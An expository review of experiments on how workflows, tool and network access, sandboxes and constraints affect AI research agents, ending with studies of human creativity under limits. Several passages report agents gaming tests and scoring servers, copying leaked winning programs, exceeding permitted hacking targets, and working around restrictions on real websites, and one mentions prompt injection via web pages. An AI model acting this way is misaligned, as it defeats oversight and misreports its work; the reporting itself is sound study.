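Smith then ran an ablation with ten versions of the system, and ten agents for each, to find out which parts of the method were responsible. All the agents used the same language model, GLM-4.7, and the same practice benchmark of 15 proteins. Smith also collected about 200 independent attempts in which a fresh agent wrote one program and stopped. The best of 15 such attempts is a fair comparison for an agent that has 15 rounds to improve its program.

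| Version | Average score after 15 rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Full method without comparing predictions with results | 0.854 |
| No prescribed method, but with record-keeping | 0.850 |
| Full method without notes on causes | 0.849 |
| No prescribed method | 0.846 |
| *Best of 15 independent attempts* | *0.846* |
| Full method without predictions | 0.843 |
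| Full method with only a total score as feedback | 0.832 |
| No prescribed method, with only a total score as feedback | 0.811 |
| Full method with a compulsory worksheet | 0.807 |
| Full method | 0.794 |

The simplest version did best and the full method did worst. The full method did worse than independent attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens, mostly because the agent kept rereading its own records. With ten agents per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more. The gap between the simplest version and the full method is that large, but most of the other gaps are smaller, so we can't tell from the table which step of the method lowered performance.

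Smith preregistered the design and the assumption that removing parts of the method could not improve the results. The planned tests checked whether removing parts made the results worse, so the finding that agents did better without the full method is exploratory. Other evidence supports it, however. In the versions that required predictions, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. The agents carried out the steps for learning from their mistakes, but their predictions did not get more accurate as a run went on.

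Smith gives more credit to the environment. An early version of the project stalled, then recovered after several changes, including real benchmark data, an evaluator the agent could neither alter nor inspect, and detailed feedback on which proteins the program handled badly. Smith says this feedback may be "the greatest single lever for progress". But the same overhaul introduced the stricter scientific method, so it's unclear which change mattered.

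In the ablation, agents following the full method did no worse when they saw only a total score instead of detailed feedback. Among agents with no prescribed method, losing the details lowered the best score they reached by an average of 0.038. The ablation didn't measure how much the locked evaluator contributed, because every version used it. A data leak during the study suggests why a locked evaluator is needed. The leak let two agents read the study's leaderboard and submit exact copies of another agent's winning program, and Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

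The workflow's disadvantage nearly disappears on a harder benchmark of 53 proteins that the agents had not practised on. The best program from the full method scored 0.877, the best from the simplest version 0.874, and the best independent attempt 0.876. The workflow wasted a lot of computing power but did not lower the quality of the best discovery. Some of the higher practice scores were misleading. In one run without a prescribed method, the agent kept raising its practice score while its score on the harder benchmark fell from 0.844 to 0.699.

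Smith concludes from these results that research agents sample and recombine what they learned in training rather than reason their way to new knowledge. Results from one model on one problem can't support such a broad claim. For someone using this model on this problem, the more practical lesson is that extra attempts would have been a better use of money than enforced deliberation.

### What the agent may change

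An agent can have a fixed workflow and still be free to produce very different things. For example, systems that evolve code repeat the same cycle of picking an earlier program, asking a language model to modify it, scoring the result and storing it. These systems differ in how much of the program the model may change.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) could change a single short function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a successor that can rewrite whole files. Users mark which parts of the code it may change and supply a separate program that scores the results.

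| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language models | Small | Among the best available |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Detailed context and feedback |
| Model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many fast processors |

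AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat them on about 20%. It also found the first method for multiplying two 4 by 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. But the two systems differ in every row of the table, so the wider code space may explain only part of the improvement.

An ablation gives a cleaner answer for one task, the search for faster matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve change only the loss function, which measures how far a candidate method is from being correct. Performance dropped significantly, although they show the result only as curves averaged over three runs and give no numbers. In one successful series of 15 changes, the unrestricted version went beyond the loss function. It replaced the optimizer, which adjusts the candidate, and chose different starting values, neither of which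 the restricted version could do.

Yueh-Han and colleagues ran a similar test on their research agents and give figures. They asked the agents to make a small model less sycophantic and limited which training methods the agents could use. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Self-distillation trains it to match the probabilities that another version of the model assigns to each answer. That version might be a copy that sees the question without the user's opinion.

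| Permitted training methods | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Any | 26.4% |
| Fine-tuning and self-distillation, with any permitted data | 18.7% |
| Fine-tuning only, with unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning only, with any permitted data | 4.5% |

The team in the last row proposed more methods than any other and still came last, so extra searching did not make up for the missing techniques. The winning method in the unrestricted run combined self-distillation with steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals directly. None of the restricted teams could use steering. More freedom doesn't guarantee a better result, though. In the last two rows, the team that could use any permitted data did slightly worse than the other team, even though it could have chosen the same public data.

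Each row is a single run. In other tests on the same problem, repeated runs of one condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions. Chance could therefore explain the drop from 26.4% to 18.7%, but is less likely to explain the much larger drops below that.

A similar limit did less obvious harm in another of the team's experiments. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. Greater freedom might have produced a higher score.

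In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) got better results by having the language model write less of the program. Language models have difficulty writing a complete program for problems with many misleading near-solutions, and often default to standard routines poorly suited to them. In ImprovEvolve, the model writes only three functions: one produces a starting solution, one improves a given solution, and one changes a solution at random. These are combined by basin-hopping, a fixed procedure from 1997, which randomly changes the best solution so far, improves the result, and keeps it only if it is better.

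One test problem is to fit 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Over three runs, ImprovEvolve got the larger hexagon's side down to an average of 3.9261, compared with 3.9309 for a system that used the same evolutionary settings and time limits but had to write the whole program. ImprovEvolve also did better on a second problem, about an inequality for functions, averaging 0.9494 against 0.9430 (higher is better). Both differences were statistically significant, though three runs per system is a small sample.

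The narrower task also produced code that worked for more problem sizes. The program ImprovEvolve developed for 11 hexagons set new records for 12, 15 and 16. The comparison system's best program produced overlapping hexagons when the researchers asked it for more than 11.

ImprovEvolve's results against AlphaEvolve are mixed. Its best packing of 11 hexagons has a side of 3.9245, shorter than AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. On the inequality, ImprovEvolve reached 0.9512 on its own, below AlphaEvolve's 0.9610. It beat that score, reaching 0.9626, only after a human expert edited its program and started it from AlphaEvolve's solution.

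These experiments fit the earlier argument that a limit is a bet on where the answer lies. Kravatskiy and colleagues relieved the model of designing a search strategy, for which people already had a good solution, and left it to work out the parts specific to each problem. The ban on all training methods except fine-tuning ruled out the techniques that turned out to work best. Novikov and colleagues also found that the right amount of freedom depends on the problem. They suspect that a short function that builds the answer directly suits problems with highly symmetric solutions, while evolving a search program works better for less regular ones.

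### With and without a template

Human-written code can also be the starting point for a whole research project. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. In one mode, people supply a working program that reproduces a well-known training method, and the system runs its planned experiments in order. In the other, the system writes its own code from scratch and tries several versions of each experiment, building on the best.

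The researchers used the freer mode to write three papers for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers gave one of them an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and rejected the other two. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had picked the system's most promising work at each stage. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

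This shows that the system can produce a publishable paper without a template, but not that it does better without one. The researchers submitted no papers from the template mode, and the freer mode also had extra computing power for its search. The freer mode still follows a workflow. It must go through the same main phases of ideas, experiments, writing and review, and its experiments have four fixed stages.

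### Freedom that agents don't use

Removing a restriction has little effect if agents keep doing what they did before. The August agents could propose almost any training method, but most teams working on the same fault chose the same method. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Yueh-Han and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each fault.

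This uniformity is not necessarily a mistake. On two faults, the agents switched to a different family of methods when it began to score better. Across all ten faults, scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. However, the teams made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of the run, before most of them had settled on one approach, so the early variety may have contributed to that progress.

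The researchers also tried forcing the agents to be more original. Another language model searched the web and rated how surprising each proposal was, and the agents could train a model only with proposals that scored above 60 out of 100. This rule removed most of the obvious options. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the best human ideas had scored 36 and 41, respectively. The agents could have tried such methods without the rule, but they did so only when it restricted their choices.

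On the benchmarks, the more original methods beat the unrestricted team's result for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking. The researchers then tested the trained models in simulated conversations designed to bring out each fault. In these tests, the more original method for power seeking made the model much safer than the conventional one did, but the more original method for sycophancy did worse than the conventional one and was barely better than no training.

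## What happens when tools and network access are taken away?

Most research agents can run code, and many can also search the web. A developer can remove either ability without changing the agent's model, goal or workflow, so the ability's effect is easier to isolate than that of a whole workflow. Surprisingly, some agents do better after the removal.

### A code interpreter that hurt the better models

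*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 324 physics tasks, with and without a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. The tasks used 108 laws that a model could not simply recall from a textbook, made by changing the mathematical form of 12 known laws, such as Newton's law of gravitation and Hooke's law for springs. A change might turn a square into a cube or an addition into a multiplication. Easy laws have one or two such changes, medium laws add one or two more, and hard laws add another one or two.

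Each law appears in three settings. In the simplest, the model chooses the inputs, such as two masses and the distance between them, and gets back the resulting force. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the model may get data only on how an object moves. It then has to work out the force using other equations that the researchers supply. The model succeeds if the law it proposes has the right form, even if the constants are wrong. Another language model judges the form, and it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time.

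| Model | Laws found without interpreter | Laws found with interpreter | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% | 14.7% | +9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% | +13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9% | 13.3% | +4.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.5% | 31.4% | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 33.7% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 37.4% | −6.0 |
| o4-mini | 47.8% | 45.1% | −2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% | −9.7 |
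| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% | −2.6 |

The interpreter helped every model that found fewer than 40% of the laws without it, and hurt every model that found more. The losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini are much larger than the variation between the four runs of each condition. Chance could explain any one of the other three losses, but the fact that all six models did worse suggests a real effect. The pattern also has exceptions within models. For example, on the hardest laws in the most complex systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 16.7% without the interpreter and 22.2% with it.

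The models didn't have to use the interpreter, so having access to it can't have reduced what they were able to do. The stronger models must have done worse because of the actions they took when it was available.

### Fitting a curve too soon

Zheng and colleagues think the interpreter makes capable models stop exploring too early. The interpreter removes a weak model's main difficulty, which is arithmetic. A strong model can do the arithmetic without it, so it uses the interpreter to refine an equation it has already chosen. That equation can fit the data well without being the right law.

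Suppose the hidden law is $y = 2\sin x$, and the model has measured only inputs between 0 and 0.5. The formula

$$y = 2x - \frac{x^3}{3}$$

matches all those measurements to within 0.1%, so a model that has just fitted it may see no reason to continue. But at $x = 3$ the formula gives −3, while the true value is about 0.28. A model without an interpreter can't get such a close fit so easily, and may go on to consider other kinds of equation.

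Three observations support this explanation. When the researchers varied how many times four of the models could run code, the strong and weak models diverged most when the limit rose from zero uses to one. GPT-5-mini used code mainly to fit functions (68.9% of its use, against 17.0% for arithmetic), while GPT-4.1 used it more for arithmetic (46.1%) than for fitting functions (25.9%). Checking hypotheses made up only 2.4% of GPT-5-mini's code use, compared with 16.2% of GPT-4.1's.

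The third observation comes from counting words in the models' reasoning. Phrases such as "what if" and "alternatively" suggest exploration, and words such as "confirm" and "verify" suggest exploitation. The exploration rate is

$$\frac{N_{\text{explore}}}{N_{\text{explore}} + N_{\text{exploit}}}.$$

It fell sharply in Gemini 2.5 Flash once the model could run code, and stayed about the same in Qwen3-235B, which the tool had helped.

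The word counts cover only two models, because the researchers could not read the reasoning of the others. Zheng and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational and suggestive, not causal. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average output also fell from about 32,100 tokens per task to 17,700 when it had the interpreter, so it may have done worse simply because it reasoned less. Shorter output can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about as much with the interpreter as without it and still found fewer laws.

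### Later tests

*Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) reports another 576 trials on these tasks, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The interpreter had helped both models before, and it helped them again. It also roughly halved the number of measurements taken by agents that chose their own experiments.

| Model and difficulty | Laws found, without → with interpreter | Measurements per trial, without → with |
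|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, easy | 20.8% → 54.2% | 43.2 → 20.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, medium | 8.3% → 16.7% | 44.0 → 22.5 |
| GPT-4.1, medium | 16.7% → 37.5% | 95.2 → 43.0 |

The interpreter seems to make agents gather less data, but these agents still found more laws. Stopping early is a problem only if the agent settles on the wrong law.

Mandve and Fernando also tested a more restrictive procedure. The model proposes laws, a separate program chooses the measurements, at most four at a time after an initial set, and the model then writes the final law from a fresh prompt, without being able to request more data. On medium tasks with the interpreter, this procedure used fewer than nine measurements per trial. It found 40.3% of the laws with GPT-4.1-mini and 43.1% with GPT-4.1, more than the freer agents did. The restrictions may not explain the improvement, because the procedure also gave the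 model automatic estimates of how each input affects the output, which the freer agents did not have. Choosing measurements at random worked about as well as choosing those for which the proposed laws predicted different results.

Models from 2026 still commit to a law early. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested three of them on NewtonBench in a simple loop of reasoning and acting. No model averaged more than 1.2 rounds of proposing a hypothesis before submitting an answer. The researchers then added a procedure called EpiCompass, which makes the model compare four candidate laws whenever it proposes one, records which experiments support or contradict each law, and has the model review that record before its final answer.

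| Model | Laws found in the simple loop | Laws found with EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% |

Kabra and colleagues saw the same weakness in their ablations on NewtonBench. Without a step that produces varied hypotheses, the language model drifted back towards the textbook laws. But unsupported claims can be a more common problem than narrow exploration. In the 243 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the simple loop that Yu and colleagues examined, the model made claims that its own data didn't support in 25.1% and explored too narrowly in 16.9%.

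Neither 2026 study compared a recent model with and without the interpreter, so it is unclear whether the tool still hurts strong models. It should do little harm to a model that considers several laws before fitting any of them. In the LongChang rooms, GPT-6 Astra did worse when it lost a tool, but that tool built physical apparatus and so supplied new data, which an interpreter can't do.

### Exam questions with and without tools

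Developers publish similar comparisons for their strongest models. A common test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, many of them scientific. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results, gives Claude Mythos Preview's scores with and without tools. For Claude Fable 5, Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* repeats Anthropic's figure for the score without tools, and OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score with tools.

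| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.0% | 63.8% | 4.8 |

Tools helped both models, but each could answer most of those questions without them. The newer model gained less, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the two Fable scores may come from slightly different setups. OpenAI's announcement gives only scores with tools: 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

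Some of Mythos Preview's 7.9-point gain may have come from extra working time rather than from the tools themselves. Besides searching the web, opening pages and running code, the model could condense its notes every 50,000 tokens and work for up to three million tokens in total.

Tools matter far more in some other tests. GDP.pdf consists of 100 prompts about real PDF documents. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.8% in the standard test, 72.7% with an internal set-up and 87.6% with Python tools. Running Python helps a lot when a model has to extract exact details from a document, but much less when the model lacks the knowledge to answer a question.

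Safeguards can lower a score even when an agent keeps all its tools. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and still led with 53%. In tests that counted refusals as failures, its ranking fell considerably. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under the name Mythos, without some of Fable's safeguards, to approved organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Comparing the two on research problems could show how much the safeguards affect performance.

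Models can reason better without tools even when they get fewer answers right. Megagon Labs' *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs* summarizes a study of 1,679 competition-level mathematics problems. Tools raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 points, but in paired comparisons of the reasoning, models without tools won up to 41.5% more often. Models with tools tended to accept a program's output as the answer without working out why it was right. This does no harm in an exam, but a researcher with no answer key needs the justification to tell a discovery from a mistake.

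### Looking up the answer

Web access can raise an agent's score without improving its capacity for discovery. Exam questions have known answers, and once a test is public, people discuss its questions online. An agent that searches for the wording of a question may find the answer in a forum or a copy of the test. Anthropic therefore blocked known sources of such answers when it tested Mythos Preview. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the transcripts, and answers that came from such sources counted as wrong.

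Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI reported in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) that search agents found a copy of the dataset with the answers for about 3% of questions from three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. When the researchers blocked the website that hosted these copies, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Copying answers to 3% of questions can add at most about three points to a total score. But today's agents search more persistently, and more copies and discussions of the questions have appeared since.

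Even when an agent searches honestly, its exam score can overstate its capacity for discovery. If an exam asks for the melting point of a rare compound, an agent that finds the value in a journal has done good research but discovered nothing. Nobody has published the answer to an open problem, so the web can supply only earlier work that might help solve it. When Claude worked on the zeros of the zeta function, for example, it used the web mainly to check earlier papers. The web is even less help with the altered laws in NewtonBench, because they exist only in the simulator.

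Agents may also make little use of the web when they have it. In Smith's study of programs that find DNA patterns, the programs ran without network access and could import little beyond numerical libraries, but the agents that wrote them could search the web. Fresh agents writing a single program searched it in about a fifth of their attempts. Agents that advised others who were stuck almost never searched, so a ban on searching would hardly have constrained them.

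### Interfaces for coding agents

Software engineering has the longest record of experiments on how to design agents' tools. In 2024, John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton introduced SWE-agent, which let a language model fix bugs in real software through an interface designed for the model. The agent viewed files 100 lines at a time, searched with a command that summarized the matches, and edited with a command that rejected changes containing syntax errors. It could also run ordinary shell commands.

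With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 11.0% for an agent with only the shell. The researchers then varied one part of the interface at a time.

| Change to the interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| Window of 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7% |
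| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |

The agent did worse with the one-at-a-time search than with no search commands. It tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget. Showing it the whole file also hurt its performance, even though this gave it more information. Much of the interface's benefit came from limiting what the model saw and catching its errors. The agent lost few actions, because it kept the shell.

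A year later, the group released mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a shell. It solved about 65% of SWE-bench Verified at release, and more than 74% with models from late 2025. Its developers concluded that improvements in models had made most of the special interface unnecessary.

That reading is plausible, but the models improved so much between the two systems that we can't tell from the scores what the interface contributes. A strong model might solve still more with better tools, but testing this would require an ablation on a new model. NewtonBench varied both the models and the tool, and found that the tool's value fell as models improved.

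Some kinds of structure still help recent models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compares Claude Code with HYVE, a fixed pipeline, at explaining what parts of a neural network do. HYVE has to observe a part, form a hypothesis and then test it by intervening in the network. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, could use its tools as it liked. On 31 tasks, both scored 0.767 on one measure, but on the other HYVE scored 0.94 and Claude Code 0.69. Claude Code ran the decisive test, intervening in the network, on only 15 of the 31 tasks. On 12 it relied on observation, and on four it guessed from examples without loading the network.

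Developers still work on interfaces, but no longer mainly by narrowing the set of commands. OpenAI's Codex, the program through which GPT-6 Astra writes software, now lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work after its working memory fills up. For a coding test called FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra additional instructions, such as reusing existing code and not creating excessive test files. These restrictions are advice in the prompt, and the interface doesn't enforce them.

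SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best systems. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra uses newer benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra scored 57.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 37.3%. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 64% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

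Such rankings are weak evidence of an interface's value. On the same tester's combined index for coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 using Claude Code, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 using Google's Antigravity. Each model ran in its own company's program, so the three-point gap could come from the models or the programs.

### Hidden and locked tests

Coding agents usually check their work by running tests, but they can also cheat to pass them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this cheating by changing the tests for programming problems so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. An agent that follows the instructions fails the test, so the pass rate is the rate of cheating.

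GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the problems in one version of the benchmark. Agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined what it meant for two values to be equal. Automated researchers have gamed their scoring servers in similar ways.

| What the agent could do with the tests | Cheating | Honest performance on the original problems |
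|---|---|---|
| Read and change them | Frequent | Full |
| Read them only | Less, as editing is impossible | Largely kept |
| Neither | Almost none | Lower |

If the tests are hidden, an agent can't tailor its code to them, but an honest agent also can't use them to find its mistakes. Making the tests read-only barely hinders honest work, which almost never requires editing them. However, agents that preferred other ways of cheating could still use them.

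Adding an action worked better with GPT-5. When the researchers let the agent stop and report that a problem seemed impossible, its cheating rate on another version of the benchmark fell from 54% to 9%. Without that option, the agent had to choose between failing and cheating.

Training may reduce the need for such barriers. OpenAI now tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Blocking that action would not have changed Astra's behaviour in the test.

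### One boundary instead of many questions

Most coding sandboxes, like Claude Code's, restrict the agent's file access and network access separately. Within those limits, the agent can rewrite the code, run programs and repeat its tests any number of times. Codex is stricter about the network than Claude Code and normally starts with network access turned off.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both network access and file access. An agent with unrestricted internet access might send private files to an attacker, for instance after reading a web page with hidden malicious instructions. If the agent could change any file, it might alter the system's settings and so bypass the network limits.

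With both restrictions in place, most commands can do little harm, and in Anthropic's own use the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. If each reply takes two minutes, reducing a job's requests from 100 to 16 cuts the agent's waiting time from 200 minutes to 32.

The 84% measures interruptions, and Anthropic published no matching figure for the quality or quantity of the work. With network access restricted, an agent that needs a new software library or public dataset can't download it until someone permits the site. For most programming this is a short delay, but a research agent is more likely to need a source that nobody thought to permit.

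Automatic review is another way to reduce the number of questions. Codex's Auto-review feature can deny an action without waiting for a person. OpenAI measured its effect using computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful mistakes.

| Model | Unsafe results without Auto-review | Unsafe results with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The review prevented most of Sol's mistakes, but Astra made few to begin with. Astra also never tried to get around a refusal, even when the reviewer was easy to evade and the task was otherwise impossible. If a check blocks legitimate work at the same rate for both models, it is much harder to justify for Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that its extra safety checks on Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, but gives no figure for how often.

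### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Incidents in cybersecurity tests had already made the company less certain about its models, and because of them it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

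There is no public estimate of how much research was lost to the suspension. It most directly limits what Anthropic can measure, since testing how well a model finds current information online requires the live web. Other tests can run on stored copies or simulated sites. OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, includes some tasks that work without internet access, and OpenAI used those for GPT-6 Astra. Offline tests are also easier to repeat because the pages don't change between runs, but they leave out tasks that depend on changing sites.

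The suspension covered evaluations, and Anthropic's models kept making discoveries. Alpöge and Claude did most of their work on the Riemann hypothesis after 9 October. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had solved two open problems in black hole physics during pre-release testing. Neither report compares the work with what the models would have done with different network access.

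## What limits do to human creators and scientists

Nobody can observe what would have happened in the autumn of 2026 if Anthropic's evaluations had stayed online, so what was lost because of the suspension will remain a guess. Studies of people offer better comparisons. Psychologists have had the same people work with and without a limit. Governments have restricted one field of science and left similar fields alone, which lets economists estimate the restriction's effect.

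People in experiments are often more creative under a constraint, whereas scientists under new restrictions have mostly published less, or published at a higher cost. These findings may not conflict, because the limits applied to different things and the studies measured success differently.

### Resources, procedures and products

*Creativity and Innovation under Constraints* (Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg, 2019) reviews 145 studies from management, marketing and related fields. It divides constraints into limits on resources, such as time, money and materials; limits on procedure, such as a fixed series of checks for every new product; and limits on the product itself, such as a cap on a car's emissions. An AI research agent can face all three kinds, such as a token budget, a prescribed workflow and a rule that the finished model must not refuse harmless requests.

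The evidence on whether spare resources help innovation is mixed. Companies with spare money and staff tend to spend more on research, apply for more patents and launch more products. But spare resources can make managers complacent, and Voss, Sirdeshmukh and Voss found in 2008 that such resources reduced exploratory innovation. Mehta and Zhu found that merely thinking about scarcity instead of abundance made people more creative, because they fixated less on familiar solutions.

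Limits on procedure have similarly mixed effects. Andrews and Farris reported in 1967 that scientists with more autonomy were more creative, although managers may also give more freedom to scientists who have already done well. In product development, explicit rules help departments coordinate and share knowledge. But companies often make a project pass a series of checkpoints, each of which can end it. When these controls are very strict, teams are less flexible and learn less, and their products are less successful.

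Limits on the product have the best record. Companies filed more patents in response to the European carbon market and to US rules on car emissions. However, counting the patents that help companies comply doesn't show what other research they gave up to fund that work. Moreau and Dahl found that design requirements made people more creative by steering them away from the most obvious solution, but only when they had enough time to search for another.

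### An inverted U

To reconcile these findings, Acar and colleagues propose that creativity first rises and then falls as constraints increase. With no constraints, people settle for the first idea that comes to mind. Moderate constraints rule out that idea and present a challenge. Severe constraints leave people with too little time, money or material to make anything new, and make them feel they have lost control of their work.

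The proposed curve has the same shape as the chemist's yield curve. Suppose that with $k$ constraints, creativity is

$$f(k) = 10k - k^2,$$

which peaks at five constraints. A study that compared one constraint with four would find a large benefit (9 against 24). A study that compared six with nine would find equally large harm (24 against 9), and a study that compared three with seven would find no effect (21 in both cases).

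An inverted U can therefore explain why studies conflict, but it could also explain almost any other results, because a researcher can always say afterwards that a study fell on one side of the peak. A proper test has to cover at least three levels of the same constraint. Some studies of time pressure and spare resources have found the predicted shape. Support for the same shape with limits on the product comes from case studies of engineers and research teams. There is no common scale for judging whether a two-week deadline or a ban on a material is moderate, so a manager can't tell from the curve where the peak is. Acar and colleagues advise companies to find it by running small experiments.

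They also argue that the peak comes earlier for radical projects than for incremental ones. A team trying to make something entirely new needs more flexibility, so it takes fewer rules to harm its work. If this is right, a level of constraint that helps a company improve its washing machines could hold back a laboratory looking for a new kind of medicine.

### A required word

*The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis* (Haught-Tromp, 2016) takes its title from a children's book that Dr. Seuss wrote with only 50 different words after a challenge from his publisher. It reports an experiment in which 64 students wrote two-line rhymes for greeting cards, with messages such as "Happy birthday" and "I am sorry". Each student wrote eight rhymes. Four had to include a noun that the researcher supplied, such as "vest", "frog" or "harp", and the other four could use any words. Half of the students wrote the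 rhymes with required nouns first, and the other half wrote them last.

Three other students rated the rhymes for creativity from 1 to 10 without knowing the hypothesis or the conditions under which each rhyme was written. Haught-Tromp excluded five students who had not followed the instructions or had left most of the task undone, and obtained these average ratings.

| | Free choice of words | Required noun |
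|---|---|---|
| Rhymes that students wrote first | 3.83 | 5.23 |
| Rhymes that students wrote second | 4.80 | 5.14 |
| All rhymes | 4.29 | 5.18 |

The overall gain of 0.89 points is large, at nearly one standard deviation. The gap is 1.40 points in the first row, which is the cleanest comparison because those students had not yet tried the other condition. Students who had practised with required nouns also wrote better rhymes once they could use any words, so some of the benefit remained after the constraint was removed.

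In a second experiment, 48 new students wrote down the first four concrete nouns that came to mind and then had to use them. The ratings were 5.13 with these nouns and 4.36 without them. The constraint therefore helped even when the students supplied the words themselves.

Requiring a noun can't have made better rhymes possible, so it must have helped the students find better ones among those they could already have written. Haught-Tromp argues that people search first among their strongest associations, which for a greeting card are clichés. One student with a free choice wrote "I will write you a letter / To help you feel better." A student who had to mention a vest could not use a stock phrase, and compared a smile to the embrace of a vest.

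The judges may instead have given the students credit for a surprise that came from the experimenter, since a vest is an odd thing to find in a love poem. The second experiment only partly answers this objection, because the students chose their nouns before they knew how they would have to use them. The judges also agreed only moderately with one another.

Haught-Tromp cites earlier experiments in which constraints that came from social control made people less creative. Their creativity fell when someone watched them, when they expected an evaluation, and when they worked for a reward agreed on in advance. People did better when the constraint applied only to the task, as when they had to combine shapes such as hooks and cylinders into a useful tool rather than any object they liked.

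### Pooled results

A single experiment with greeting cards can't establish a general effect. Damadzic and colleagues pooled many studies in a 2022 meta-analysis and found a significant positive relationship between constraints and creativity, as Tromp and Glăveanu report in *A Model of Creative Aging (MOCA)*. Damadzic and colleagues also emphasize that the effect depends on other factors, so the average effect is a poor guide to the effect of any particular limit. Tromp and Glăveanu think the outcome depends on the combination of constraint, person, task and situation.

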